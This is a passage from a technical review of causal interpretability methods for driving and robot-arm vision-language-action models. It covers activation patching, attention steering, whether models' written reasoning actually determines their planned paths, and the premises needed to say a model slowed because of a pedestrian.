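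Suppose the hidden state is (4, 1) for the original image and (0, 0.8) for the edited one, and the planner's path length in metres is ten times the second coordinate. The paths are then 10 m and 8 m long. Restoring the first coordinate of the edited state to its original value gives (4, 0.8) and leaves the path at 8 m, while restoring only the second gives (0, 1) and brings the path back to 10 m. Yet the first coordinate accounts for more than 99% of the squared distance between the two states, because it changed by 4 and the second by only 0.2. A plot of distances would therefore reflect almost entirely a change that has no effect on the path.

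### Restoring and disrupting

The experimenter can also copy a state from the edited run into the original run and measure how much of the original path is lost. This tests whether the response depends on that state, whereas copying from the original run into the edited run tests whether the state is enough to bring the response back.

The two tests agree when the effects of different components simply add up, but often they don't. Suppose components A and B both have the value 1 when the pedestrian is visible and 0 after the edit, and the car brakes for the pedestrian in one of three ways:

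| Rule for braking | Restore A alone | Disrupt A alone |
|---|---|---|
| A or B is enough | All the braking returns | No braking is lost |
| A and B are both needed | No braking returns | All the braking is lost |
| Each adds half | Half returns | Half is lost |

In the first row, B acts as a backup for A, and an experimenter who only disrupts would wrongly dismiss both components. In the second row, an experimenter who only restores would make the same mistake. Patching A and B together gives the full effect in every row, so combinations are worth testing, although 36 layers form 630 pairs. Backup inside the network differs from having two sufficient causes in the scene, because here a single pedestrian activates both components.

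A network may also compensate for the intervention. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, cite earlier work on language models in which later components partly made up for a disrupted one. They suggest this may explain some odd results in the late layers of two robot models, but they did not test that explanation.

### Evidence from vision-language models

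In *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026) patched between matched images in three vision-language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In one pair, the question is whether it is safe to cross at a traffic light, and the safe answer differs between the two images. They patched in both directions and measured the probability of "Yes" relative to "No".

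Patching the image tokens of the edited region in earlier layers changed the answer, while patching the final token changed it only in later layers. This is good evidence that information about the edit moves from the image tokens to the final token as depth increases. The researchers note that a successful patch does not show that the state was necessary, and that a weak effect at one position does not rule out information spread over several positions. Also, in 46 of the 60 image pairs, the editor had changed pixels outside the intended region, and the region patches left most of those differences in place.

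Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, first chose a layer by correlation and then patched it. They showed ten vision-language models pictures such as a blue banana and asked for the colour. To choose the layer, they used a logit lens on the last token to trace how deep in the network "blue" overtakes "yellow". They copied the hidden states at that layer from a yellow-banana run into the blue-banana run. They did this for 100 pictures in each of nine models.

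| Tokens patched | Answers that flipped to the usual colour |
|---|---|
| All tokens | 60–84% |
| Image tokens only | 51–84% |
| Text tokens only | 0–2% |
| Last token only | 0–1% |

The flips in the first row don't distinguish the chosen layer from the others, though Nooralahzadeh and colleagues take them as confirmation that it affects the answer. Once a patch replaces every token's state, all later layers work from the yellow-banana states, so the first word of the answer should match the yellow-banana run whichever layer the experimenter picks.

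The other rows show that at this depth the image tokens still hold nearly everything that matters for the colour. Replacing the last token's state hardly changes the answer, presumably because later layers can still get the colour from the image tokens. Patching only the last token would therefore have made the layer seem irrelevant.

The same study found that the distance between the internal blue-banana and yellow-banana states was about the same whether the model answered "blue" or "yellow". As a predictor of the answer, this distance scored 0.528, where 0.5 is chance. As in the toy case, a large difference between runs did not indicate what the model did with it.

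### Evidence from robot arms

Robot-control models are closer to Alpamayo 1 in design. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* covers three: π0.5, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot. In each, a vision-language model supplies information to a separate action expert at every layer. The researchers placed two objects, such as an apple and a banana, in front of a robot arm and told it to pick up one. They then swapped the objects, changed the instruction or did both, and patched activations between runs that used the same noise. They used 13 pairs of objects and eight noise seeds for patches inside the vision-language model.

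They first patched only what the expert receives from the vision-language model, without changing the vision-language model's own computation. The effect was concentrated in a few mid-to-late layers:

| Model | Best single layer | Best three neighbouring layers |
|---|---|---|
| MolmoBot | over 50% | close to 70% |
| π0.5 | over 35% | over 70% |
| MolmoAct2 | nearly 30% | over 40% |

The percentages are shares of the shift from one object to the other. When the researchers changed both the instruction and the layout so that the target stayed in the same place, the same patches produced a shift of at most 2.2%. The expert therefore seems to receive the target's location rather than the object's name or the table's layout.

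The researchers then patched hidden states inside the vision-language model and ran its later layers on the result. The layout of the objects mattered at the image tokens in early layers, and the identity of the requested object mattered at the noun in the instruction. Deeper in the network, the target's location was spread over other text tokens. At layer 18 of MolmoAct2, patching four tokens (the noun, a full stop and two occurrences of "the") produced 89% of the effect of patching all the text.

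A driving model could likewise hold information about a pedestrian at tokens with no obvious connection to one. In MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot, image tokens come before the instruction, so they cannot depend on it. In Alpamayo 1, past motion comes after the images, so image tokens cannot reflect the recorded speed. The model can combine the pedestrian's position with that speed only at a later token or in the trajectory expert. Comparing only the pedestrian's patches and the handoff token could miss that calculation.

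To test the narrow band in practice, the researchers trained a version of MolmoBot in which only layers 23 to 25 of 36 feed the expert. It succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 simulated episodes, compared with 46.9% for the released model with all 36 connections, each with a margin of 1.7 points. Three connections are enough for a model trained with only those three, but the released model may still use the other 33. When the researchers patched everything except its strongest connections, appreciable effects remained.

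A second comparison bears more directly on the released model. The researchers cut that model down to a single connection and trained it for another 50,000 steps. It reached 44.5% with layer 24 connected, but only 17.8% with layer 12. They don't report training a model from the start with layer 12 alone, so we can't tell whether layer 12 is a poor source of information for any expert or only for one whose weights already fit layer 24.

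The researchers patched activations only at the first moment of a task and tested only two possible locations. They moved objects but never removed them, so the response to a removed pedestrian could pass through different parts of the model.

### Patching close to the output

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports a much stronger effect from copying hidden states throughout a robot's movement. While π0.5 was doing one task, the researchers replaced the states in layers 16 and 17 of its action expert with states recorded during another. Excluding near ties, the resulting actions were closer to those of the second task than those of the first in 99.6% of cases. The figure was 52.1% for SmolVLA, a smaller model in which the expert and the vision-language model connect differently. Random changes of the same size had a chance-level effect.

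In a test with a real robot arm, the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position in the recording. With the copied states, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials. The researchers conclude that the model represents a movement tied to fixed coordinates rather than a general idea of the task.

Layers 16 and 17 are the last two of the expert's 18 layers, though, so copying them is nearly the same as copying the action. The arm will then go to the old position even if the model normally computes each movement from the object's position. Similarly, patching all the expert's tokens just before the output in a driving model would restore almost the whole path. It is more useful to measure how early in the network a patch starts to work.

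### Attention biasing in Alpamayo 1

In *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (August 2026), Nagendra Prasad, Ullrich and Graichen intervened inside Alpamayo 1, which they call by its older name. They changed the model's attention instead of copying states. In 50 synthetic lane-change scenes, they used a detector to find the vehicle ahead and added up to 4 to the attention scores of the image tokens covering it. Adding 4 multiplies the weight of those tokens by about 55 relative to the others, because attention weights depend on the exponential of the score.

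They then applied the strongest setting to different groups of layers in five scenes:

| Layers with the bias | Average path shift (cm) |
|---|---|
| First 8 | 2.0 |
| Middle 8 | 9.7 |
| Last 4 | 11.5 |
| Last 8 | 16.7 |
| Last 16 | 42.0 |
| All 36 | 67.6 |

Only the three groups of eight are directly comparable, because the shift also grows with the number of layers. Among those, later layers had more effect.

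The researchers logged every attention call and found that the bias had reached only the trajectory expert, because the language model's attention ran through code that ignored the bias. The table therefore compares the depths at which extra attention from the expert to the vehicle's tokens moves the path. It does not show where the language model processes the vehicle.

The result fits the robot evidence that action experts rely on mid-to-late layers, but only weakly supports it, because the researchers tested just five scenes and boosted only tokens showing the vehicle. A 55-fold boost to a patch of road might move the path just as far. Nagendra Prasad and colleagues call boosting other tokens the most important missing experiment and do not claim that the response is specific to the vehicle.

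Their noise measurements strongly support sharing noise between runs. In three scenes, the bias moved the path by 0.107 m on average, while a new seed moved it by 3.23 m. The shift from a new seed is far larger than the 0.68 m that Theodoridis and colleagues measured for Alpamayo 1.5, perhaps because the three scenes were synthetic and had one camera view and an invented motion history.

### States that never occur naturally

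A patch can create a combination of values that no image would produce. In the toy case, restoring the first coordinate gives (4, 0.8), which occurs in neither run. Suppose the planner has another unit that computes

u = max(0, first coordinate − 4.5 × second coordinate)

and shortens the path by 10u metres. For the original image, 4 − 4.5 is negative, so u is zero. It is also zero for the edited image, and the two paths are still 10 m and 8 m. But for the patched state, u = 4 − 3.6 = 0.4, and the path shrinks from 8 m to 4 m. The share restored is −200%. An experimenter might conclude that the first coordinate has a powerful influence on braking, although this unit was inactive for both real images.

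Patching at partial strength can reveal such a case. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues mixed the two states at strengths of 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. In the toy case, the path would stay at 8 m for the first three strengths and drop to 4 m at 100%. A real threshold in the model could also cause a jump, so a jump is only a reason to look more closely.

It also helps to patch together parts that normally change together. If an experimenter restores only layer 20 of what the expert reads, the pedestrian is present at that layer and absent from layers 19 and 21. Patching three neighbouring layers, as the robot researchers did, makes the mismatch less abrupt. Another control is to copy in a state from an unrelated scene, which tests whether any different state would have the same effect as the intended one. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026), a study of language models, includes a control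 of this kind.

### Choosing what to measure

The formula for the share restored counts only movement along the line between the edited path and the original one. A patch that pushes the car 2 m sideways could score zero if the two paths differed only in braking. The robot researchers therefore also measured the total displacement, and the same layers stood out.

Dividing by the original shift can give misleading scores when that shift is small. If removing a parked car moves the path by 2 cm, a patch that moves it by 5 cm in the same direction scores 250%. Pairs in which the edit barely changed the path are better left out.

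Outputs that involve a choice can hide partial effects. SMTS picks the best of 50 candidate paths, so a patch might close 90% of the gap between two candidates' scores without changing the chosen path. The difference in scores is a better measure in this case. Probabilities can also obscure partial effects. If an edit lowers the probability of an answer from 99.9% to 0.1%, a patch that restores a quarter of the underlying score difference raises the probability only to about 3%.

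Wulff and Cangelosi patched the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 and measured error against a human demonstration. Like minADE in the object-removal study by Panda and colleagues, this measure can miss a change of action that leaves the error the same. With this measure, negative effects also have a simpler explanation than compensation inside the network, since an altered instruction may happen to bring the action closer to the demonstration.

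The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. For GR00T N1.5, *Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports that copied states dominated the robot's behaviour in 57.0% of cases when measured by the similarity of its action commands, but in only 6.7% when measured by the velocity of its hand.

When the edit removes a pedestrian, a sensible main measure would be the distance the car plans to travel in the first three seconds, with the total path shift reported alongside it.

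### An experiment for the trajectory expert

No published study appears to copy hidden states between runs on original and edited images in a camera-based driving model. Manalu and colleagues removed objects and reran all of Alpamayo 1. Researchers have changed individual features in planners that score candidate paths, but have not copied features from a run on the edited image into a run on the original.

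Patching could test Panda and colleagues' claim that the trajectory expert amplifies tiny differences at the handoff token. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) confirms that each expert layer reads the cache of the language-model layer with the same number, so that cache is the place to patch.

The experimenter would start with pairs in which an object disappears from every frame and camera and the path moves much further than it does after harmless edits. Past motion stays the same, and both runs use the original run's written reasoning so that their tokens line up. After saving both caches, the experimenter runs the expert on the edited cache with one group of tokens restored to its original values at all 36 layers. Every run in a comparison starts from the same noise, and the experimenter repeats the comparison with perhaps eight different noise draws.

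| Tokens restored | What a large share restored would show |
|---|---|
| The object's image tokens | The expert can respond to the object from where it stood |
| All other image tokens | Information about the object has spread across the images |
| Past motion, prompt and reasoning | Later tokens hold enough visual information to change the path |
| The handoff token alone | A small difference at this token is enough to move the path |

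If the expert amplifies the handoff token's small difference, restoring that token should recover much of the original path. If restoring it recovers almost nothing and restoring the image tokens recovers nearly everything, amplification isn't needed to explain the path shifts. Disrupting the same groups of tokens in the original run would show whether each can compensate for the other.

The experimenter can then find the relevant depth by patching three neighbouring layers at a time for the group with the largest effect. These patches take fairly little compute because only the expert has to run again. To find where the language model forms the information, the experimenter has to copy hidden states inside the model and let its later layers recompute.

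Restoring every token after one language-model layer is more informative here than in the banana experiment. A patch after layer 20 restores the caches of layers 21 to 36, but the expert still reads the first 20 layers' caches from the edited image. If the patch fully restores the original path, the expert did not need the earlier caches for this response.

Several checks would catch programming errors. Copying a run's cache into itself should change nothing. *VLADriveBench* (2026) used this check when inserting reasoning text into the Alpamayo models, and with a fixed seed both the cache and the path came out identical. Copying the whole original cache into the edited run should restore the original path exactly, since the expert gets information about the images only from the cache. The experimenter should also log which parts of the network each patch reached, as Nagendra Prasad and colleagues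 did. Patching an equal number of road tokens would provide a comparison.

Testing every token at every layer would take 108,216 patches per image pair. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all these patches at once by multiplying the difference between two states by the gradient of the output. Wulff and Cangelosi found a correlation of 0.946 between these estimates and the results of real patches in GR00T N1.7, but only 0.089 in π0.5. Alpamayo 1's expert attends to its own tokens and the language model's together, as π0.5's does, so estimates for Alpamayo 1 would need checking against real patches.

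SMTS would be an easier first test because only its query token needs patching. An experimenter could restore that token to its original value after each of the four blocks in turn. Restoring it after the fourth block must bring back the whole original path. If it were restored after the second block, the last two blocks would still use the edited image, and the share of the path recovered would show how much of the response the first two blocks had already determined.

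## Written reasoning, internal computation and the path driven

In a VLA, "the model's reasoning" can mean either the text that the model generates, such as "slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crossing", or the computation that turns images and past motion into a path. A layer comparison measures parts of that computation. The text is evidence about the computation only if the two are connected, which researchers have to test.

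Suppose a model writes that sentence and plans to slow down. The trajectory expert may have used the sentence, picked up the pedestrian from the image tokens, or continued the braking in the record of past motion. The text and the path would look the same in all three cases. In some designs, the text cannot influence the path. Manalu and colleagues left OmniDrive out of their tests because its planning head does not receive the generated reasoning. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) warns that in such cases the text may only justify the action after the fact.

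Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, separate functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. In their strictest version of faithfulness, all influence runs along one chain:

images → scene description → justification → chosen manoeuvre → path

Foutter and colleagues call a model mechanistically faithful if overwriting "keep lane" with "turn right" in its written reasoning makes the path turn right, and the images have no other route by which to override that change. The Alpamayo models don't meet this standard, because their experts read the image tokens directly, and text swaps in *ReactBench-AD* showed that the images had more influence than the text.

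A weaker test checks only whether the description fits the scene, the justification fits the description, and so on down to the path. Foutter and colleagues prove that a mechanistically faithful model always passes a perfect version of this test. But a model that computes its path separately from its written reasoning can also pass. Rewarding consistency during training makes this problem worse, because the model then learns to make its text and path agree.

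### Editing the text

Manalu and colleagues tested the connection between written reasoning and the planned path in AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5. They let each model write its reasoning, edited the text, and had the model plan a path from the edited version with the same images, past motion and seed. They used 799 scenes from DriveLM, which adds language annotations to nuScenes, and 349 from NVIDIA's dataset, with three seeds each.

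There were five edits: deleting the text, replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length, inserting a decision from another scene, having a language model rewrite the decision as a different one, and negating it with a fixed template. Since harmless rewording can also move a path, the researchers had the language model paraphrase each text and computed

effect = shift from the edit − shift from the paraphrase.

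The table gives this effect in metres, averaged over the path. The last column is the shift from blanking the cameras.

| Model | Scenes | Deleted | Filler | Other scene's decision | Rewritten decision | Negated decision | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION | DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
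| AutoVLA | NVIDIA | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo 1 | NVIDIA | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | NVIDIA | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION need some text in the usual place, but its meaning matters much less. In Alpamayo 1.5, the meaning matters more than whether the text is there. Deleting the text moved the path no further than paraphrasing it, while a contradictory decision moved the path by about half a metre or more. This is plausibly because the expert can get nearly everything it needs from the images and past motion, so the text has little effect unless it contradicts them.

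The largest effect in Alpamayo 1.5 was 19.46% of the effect of blanking its cameras, and Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and action are weakly coupled. But blanking every camera is such an extreme change that almost any other effect is small by comparison. An average shift of 0.64 m, with the end point moving by 2.09 m, is larger than the 0.41 m average that Panda and colleagues measured when they removed an object from Alpamayo 1's view. The scenes and models differ, but by that comparison the text has a sizeable influence.

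A small effect isn't always a fault. If the edited text says the road is clear while a pedestrian is visible, a safe model should keep braking. The measure also ignores direction, so it doesn't show whether the path changed to match the new text.

The greater influence of text on Alpamayo 1.5 can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone. Manalu and colleagues describe the two Alpamayo models as differing only in their later training, with reinforcement learning added for Alpamayo 1.5, but according to NVIDIA, the newer model also has a different backbone.

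### Removing the objects that the text names

In a second experiment, Manalu and colleagues left the text unchanged and erased the object that the model had named as its reason. They used ObjectClear, which human raters had scored 4.61 out of 5, compared with 3.65 for RORem and 3.40 for DiffuEraser. The raters judged how realistic the result looked, how completely each tool removed the object and its visual effects, and how well it preserved the rest of the image. ObjectClear can alter pixels outside the object's outline, so it can also remove shadows, reflections and glare.

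The researchers corrected the outlines by hand and produced edits for 157 objects named by Alpamayo 1.5, 164 by Alpamayo 1 and 104 by AutoVLA. When each model ran again, its new text no longer mentioned the removed object. This is good evidence that the text depends on the images, but it is no evidence that the object had influenced the path, because a separate captioning program would also stop mentioning a removed object.

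The new path did not always match the new text. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. After the edit, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but the path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues show examples of such mismatches but do not report how often they occur.

Foutter and colleagues report rates for a similar test. They edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes and had Google's Gemini judge the responses. Alpamayo 1.5's text was appropriate to the hazard in 16.9% of cases and its path in 15.4%, but both were appropriate, and for the same reason, in only 4.6%. These percentages correspond to 11, 10 and 3 of 65 scenes. In about seven scenes, the path was appropriate to the hazard without a matching explanation, so inadequate text does not prove that the model's computation missed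 the hazard.

### Stated and planned directions

Manalu and colleagues also checked unedited outputs in which the text described a definite move to the left or right. They compared that direction with the side on which the planned path ended.

| Model | Scenes | Path ended on the stated side | Median gap between "left" and "right" paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 7.06 m |
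| AutoVLA | NVIDIA | 66 of 74 | – |
| Alpamayo 1 | NVIDIA | 59 of 121 | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | NVIDIA | 71 of 155 | 0.01 m |

For both Alpamayo models, the stated direction predicted the end point no better than chance. The shape of the road could explain much of this result. The models often write about a slight nudge within the lane. A car moving at 10 m/s covers 64 m in 6.4 seconds, and over that distance a gentle bend with a radius of 500 m shifts the lane sideways by about 4 m. A car that nudges half a metre to the right on a left-hand bend therefore still ends up well to the left. Measuring each path from the centre of its lane would be a fairer test.

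AutoVLA's path matched its stated direction in over 90% of the DriveLM scenes, yet changing the meaning of its text hardly moved the path. The text and path probably agree because AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, and a command to turn left could produce both a text about turning left and a path to the left. Their agreement is therefore poor evidence that one depends on the other. Writing the text first doesn't guarantee that the path depends on it either. In *Counterfactual VLA* (2025), the model revises its stated manoeuvres before it generates the path, but testing whether the path follows the revision would still require editing the text.

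### The decoupling hypothesis

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, propose that reasoning is a by-product of ordinary training and does not determine the plan. They built about 50,000 examples from nuPlan, a collection of recorded drives, and had GPT-4.1 write an explanation for each human driver's path. They then trained versions of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL with different parts of the data missing. They scored each version using nuPlan's scoring over three seconds, and higher scores are better.

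| What the version was trained with | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, past motion and route, written reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Images, past motion and route | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Past motion and route only | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Images and written reasoning only | 54.56 | 79.19 |

Neither the reasoning nor the images improved the score. But the scores come from separately trained models, so they show only that a model can score well without reasoning. A model trained to write reasoning might still use it.

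Song and colleagues did edit the reasoning of a fixed model in one test, although Manalu and colleagues criticise their study for never doing so. Replacing the decision in the generated text with an incompatible one lowered the open-loop score only from 92.56 to 92.39. An average score can hide changes in individual paths, so measuring the shift in each path directly would have been more informative.

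The researchers got stronger evidence by mirroring the sideways part of the car's past motion and leaving the images unchanged. In every output they inspected, the written reasoning still supported the correct turn, but the path followed the false history the other way.

They also report that, in the last layer, 27.0% of the path tokens' attention went to past motion and route, 19.4% to the reasoning and 1.8% to the images. They call reasoning and planning almost entirely disconnected, which is hard to reconcile with a 19.4% share. Attention shares are also a poor measure of influence, because they don't show what the attended tokens contributed.

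It is doubtful how far the hypothesis extends to other models. Giving Song and colleagues' model images from a contradictory scene lowered its score by only 0.2 points, so it made little use of vision. By contrast, blanking the cameras moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by 3.28 m. Results from Song and colleagues' model are therefore weak evidence of how text affects a model that uses its images.

### CausalDriveBench

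Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, ask whether driving models can tell which objects matter. They sort the objects in nuScenes scenes into three groups:

- active: removing the object over the previous two seconds would change the car's speed, acceleration or heading now
- dormant: the object has no effect yet, but one physically possible change within half a second would give it one, as when a pedestrian steps off the kerb
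- distractor: the object is visible but neither active nor dormant, like a van parked well out of the way

A language model drafted these labels, and human reviewers corrected them in 46% of the scenes. The labels describe what should affect the recorded car's driving, not what influenced any particular model.

The benchmark has 7,285 questions about such scenes. Alpamayo 1.5 answered 36.9% correctly, and the general-purpose model Cosmos-Reason2 answered 70.6% correctly. Guessing would score 45.8%. Answers in the wrong format counted as errors, which may partly explain why Alpamayo 1.5 scored below chance.

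Across 13 models, answer accuracy had a correlation of only about −0.1 with the error of the planned paths. Chembu and colleagues call the two abilities statistically decoupled. With so few models, though, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.6 to +0.5, so a substantial relationship is still possible. A correlation across models also can't show whether text affects the path within any one model.

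The study includes a layer comparison as well. For each layer, the researchers computed the effective rank, which estimates how many directions the hidden states vary in:

effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of the variance along the i-th main direction. It is 1 if all the variation lies along a single line. For three of the four kinds of question, the average over the last ten layers was between 1.4 and 3.7 in Alpamayo 1.5, compared with 43 to 58 in Cosmos-Reason2. Word predictions decoded from these layers also hardly changed from one layer to the next. Chembu and colleagues conclude that Alpamayo 1.5's last layers have stopped doing useful work on such questions.

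This finding concerns only the text. The trajectory expert reads keys and values at every depth, and those can matter for the path even when the next word is already determined. A single coordinate with very large variance could also bring the effective rank close to 1 while the other coordinates still held plenty of information.

### Does the text move Alpamayo 1.5's path?

Chembu and colleagues also tried five replacement texts in a scene where the car accelerates through a green light. The texts called for caution, emergency braking, hard acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. Alpamayo 1.5's path stayed essentially the same with all five, which seems to contradict the shifts of about half a metre that Manalu and colleagues measured.

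A result from one scene can't outweigh a result from 349, and an average of half a metre is compatible with no response in many of them. But Alpamayo 1.5's path also failed to respond to the replacement text when the researchers masked both the images and the past motion, which left the text as the only description of the scene. This raises the suspicion that the replacement text never reached the expert. Nagendra Prasad and colleagues found this kind of fault in their own experiment by logging every attention call. A similar log would show whether it happened here.

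*ReactBench-AD* supports Manalu and colleagues, because a fixed instruction to stop made more of Alpamayo 1.5's plans collision-free. The text therefore very probably influences this model's path, though less than the images do. This conclusion doesn't carry over to AutoVLA, ORION or the models that Song and colleagues trained.

### From a layer comparison to a reason

Suppose that removing a pedestrian changes a model's hidden states and the planned path no longer slows down. To get from the layer comparison to "the model slowed because of the pedestrian", an experimenter needs five premises:

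1. The edit changed only the pedestrian.
2. The hidden states of the two runs differ by more than the noise floor.
3. The difference encodes the pedestrian.
4. The path depends on that encoding.
5. The dependence holds across scenes in the way that such a reason would require.

If each premise had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be 59%.

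An experimenter who only wants to know whether the pedestrian's presence affected this path needs only a clean edit and the paths the model produces from the original and edited images. The premises about hidden states support the stronger claim that the model registered a pedestrian and used that information.

### The edit changed only the pedestrian

Even perfect inpainting doesn't recreate the scene as it would have been without the pedestrian. The car ahead may have stopped for the same person, and it is still stopped in the edited image. Inserting a pedestrian into a clear road, as Theodoridis and colleagues do, avoids this problem because nobody in the recording was reacting to one. Edits that shouldn't affect driving then show how much of the difference between the original and edited results comes from the editing tool.

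The premise fails when an edit erases a vehicle but leaves the glare of its tail lights, as in the edits that Manalu and colleagues discarded. The model could still infer from the glare that a vehicle is braking, so an unchanged path would not show that the model ignored vehicles.

### The hidden states differ beyond the noise floor

This premise is too easy to satisfy when the noise floor is zero, as it is for Alpamayo 1's image tokens when only the seed changes. Comparing 36 layers for each of three groups of tokens also makes 108 comparisons, and about five would pass a 5% threshold by chance.

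A stricter test would use half the scenes to choose one layer and one group of tokens, then use the other half to compare each removal with 19 harmless edits of the same area. If removing a pedestrian were no different from a harmless edit, such as repainting the road, it would produce the largest of the 20 differences only one time in 20. The published Alpamayo 1 curves include no harmless edits for comparison, so nobody can yet tell which of their differences would pass this test.

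### The difference encodes the pedestrian

When a model brakes for a pedestrian, its hidden states may contain both "pedestrian" and "brake". Removing the pedestrian changes both, so a probe trained on such pairs could be reading the plan instead of its cause. Scenes in which the two come apart would show which one it reads:

| Scene | A pedestrian signal | A braking signal |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the road, car brakes | High | High |
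| Pedestrian on the pavement, car drives on | High | Low |
| Stopped car ahead, car brakes | Low | High |
| Clear road, car drives on | Low | Low |

The controls for traces left by image editing and for streets the model has memorised still apply. The premise failed when Kenny and colleagues tested it on a real car, where the label "approaching stopped vehicle" described neither the scene nor whatever had triggered the concept.

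### The path depends on that encoding

Patching a whole hidden state restores everything that the edit changed in it, including the background and any traces of the tool. If the path returns, the experimenter knows that something in that state matters, but not that it was the pedestrian signal. A narrower patch restores only the part along the direction w that a probe found. With h from the original run, h′ from the edited run and w of length one,

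h_patched = h′ + [(h − h′) · w] w.

The premise has good support if this patch restores the slowing and an equally large patch in an unrelated direction does not. A failed patch is harder to interpret, because the model may have copies of the signal at other tokens.

The premise fails in ReCogDrive, whose original action head made almost no use of the information it received about a blocked road.

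### The dependence holds across scenes

A single scene can show that a pedestrian caused the model to slow, but testing whether it slowed because the pedestrian was in its way requires several scenes. If that was the reason, the model should also slow for a pedestrian in a different coat, slow more when the person is closer, and drive on when the same person stands behind a fence. The experimenter can write down the expected pattern in advance and then move one rendered figure through these positions. The active, dormant and distractor categories of *CausalDriveBench* would help in choosing the positions.

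No finite test can guarantee that the pattern will hold in the next scene, so the result should be a rate for a stated kind of scene. A model that passed in all of 60 independent scenes could still have a true failure rate as high as about 5%.

The premise fails in the tests where Yang and colleagues removed the pedestrian from camera images. The car's paths depended on the pedestrian, but not in the way avoidance would require, because the pedestrian's presence reduced the car's clearance about as often as it increased it.

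### Whether causal evidence is enough

For an engineer, evidence of this kind may be all that matters. In *DRIV-EX*, Cardiel, Zablocki and colleagues (2026) take this approach to a highway planner that reads text descriptions of traffic. They search for the smallest change to a description that flips the planner's decision, such as a slight shift in another vehicle's position or speed. They then use the biases they find to make the planner safer. They consider written explanations too risky to rely on, and cite a count in which 63% of recent papers on autonomous systems treated such text as a way to interpret the model.

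On this view, each method adds to the evidence. Editing the image shows that the pedestrian affects the model's driving, patching shows where in the network it has that effect, and testing many scenes shows how reliable the effect is. These methods don't require deciding whether the model reasons, and Theodoridis and colleagues improved ReCogDrive's braking without settling that question.

The opposing view is that the five premises are too weak to justify the word "reasoning". A thermostat turns on the heating because the room is cold. Its sensor encodes the temperature, the heating depends on the sensor, and the pattern holds in every room, but few people would say that a thermostat reasons. Foutter and colleagues require intermediate steps that determine the action. Chembu and colleagues look for the ability to work out what would happen if the scene were different, and they don't accept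 a fluent explanation or an accurate path as evidence of that ability.

The thermostat objection seems right about the word, but it doesn't undermine the claim that the model slowed because of the pedestrian. How a model will behave in unfamiliar situations is still in dispute. A model that has only learned to brake for pedestrians may have no useful response to a fallen tree, while one that works through the steps could determine that the next lane is free and that it is allowed to cross the line.

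Foutter and colleagues tested a version of this idea by training a planner to keep its text consistent with the scene and the path. The planner's path responded appropriately in 21 of the 66 scenes with painted hazards, compared with 16 for a planner trained from the same starting point on path error alone. The difference is about one standard error, so it is weak evidence that more consistent reasoning improves driving in rare situations.
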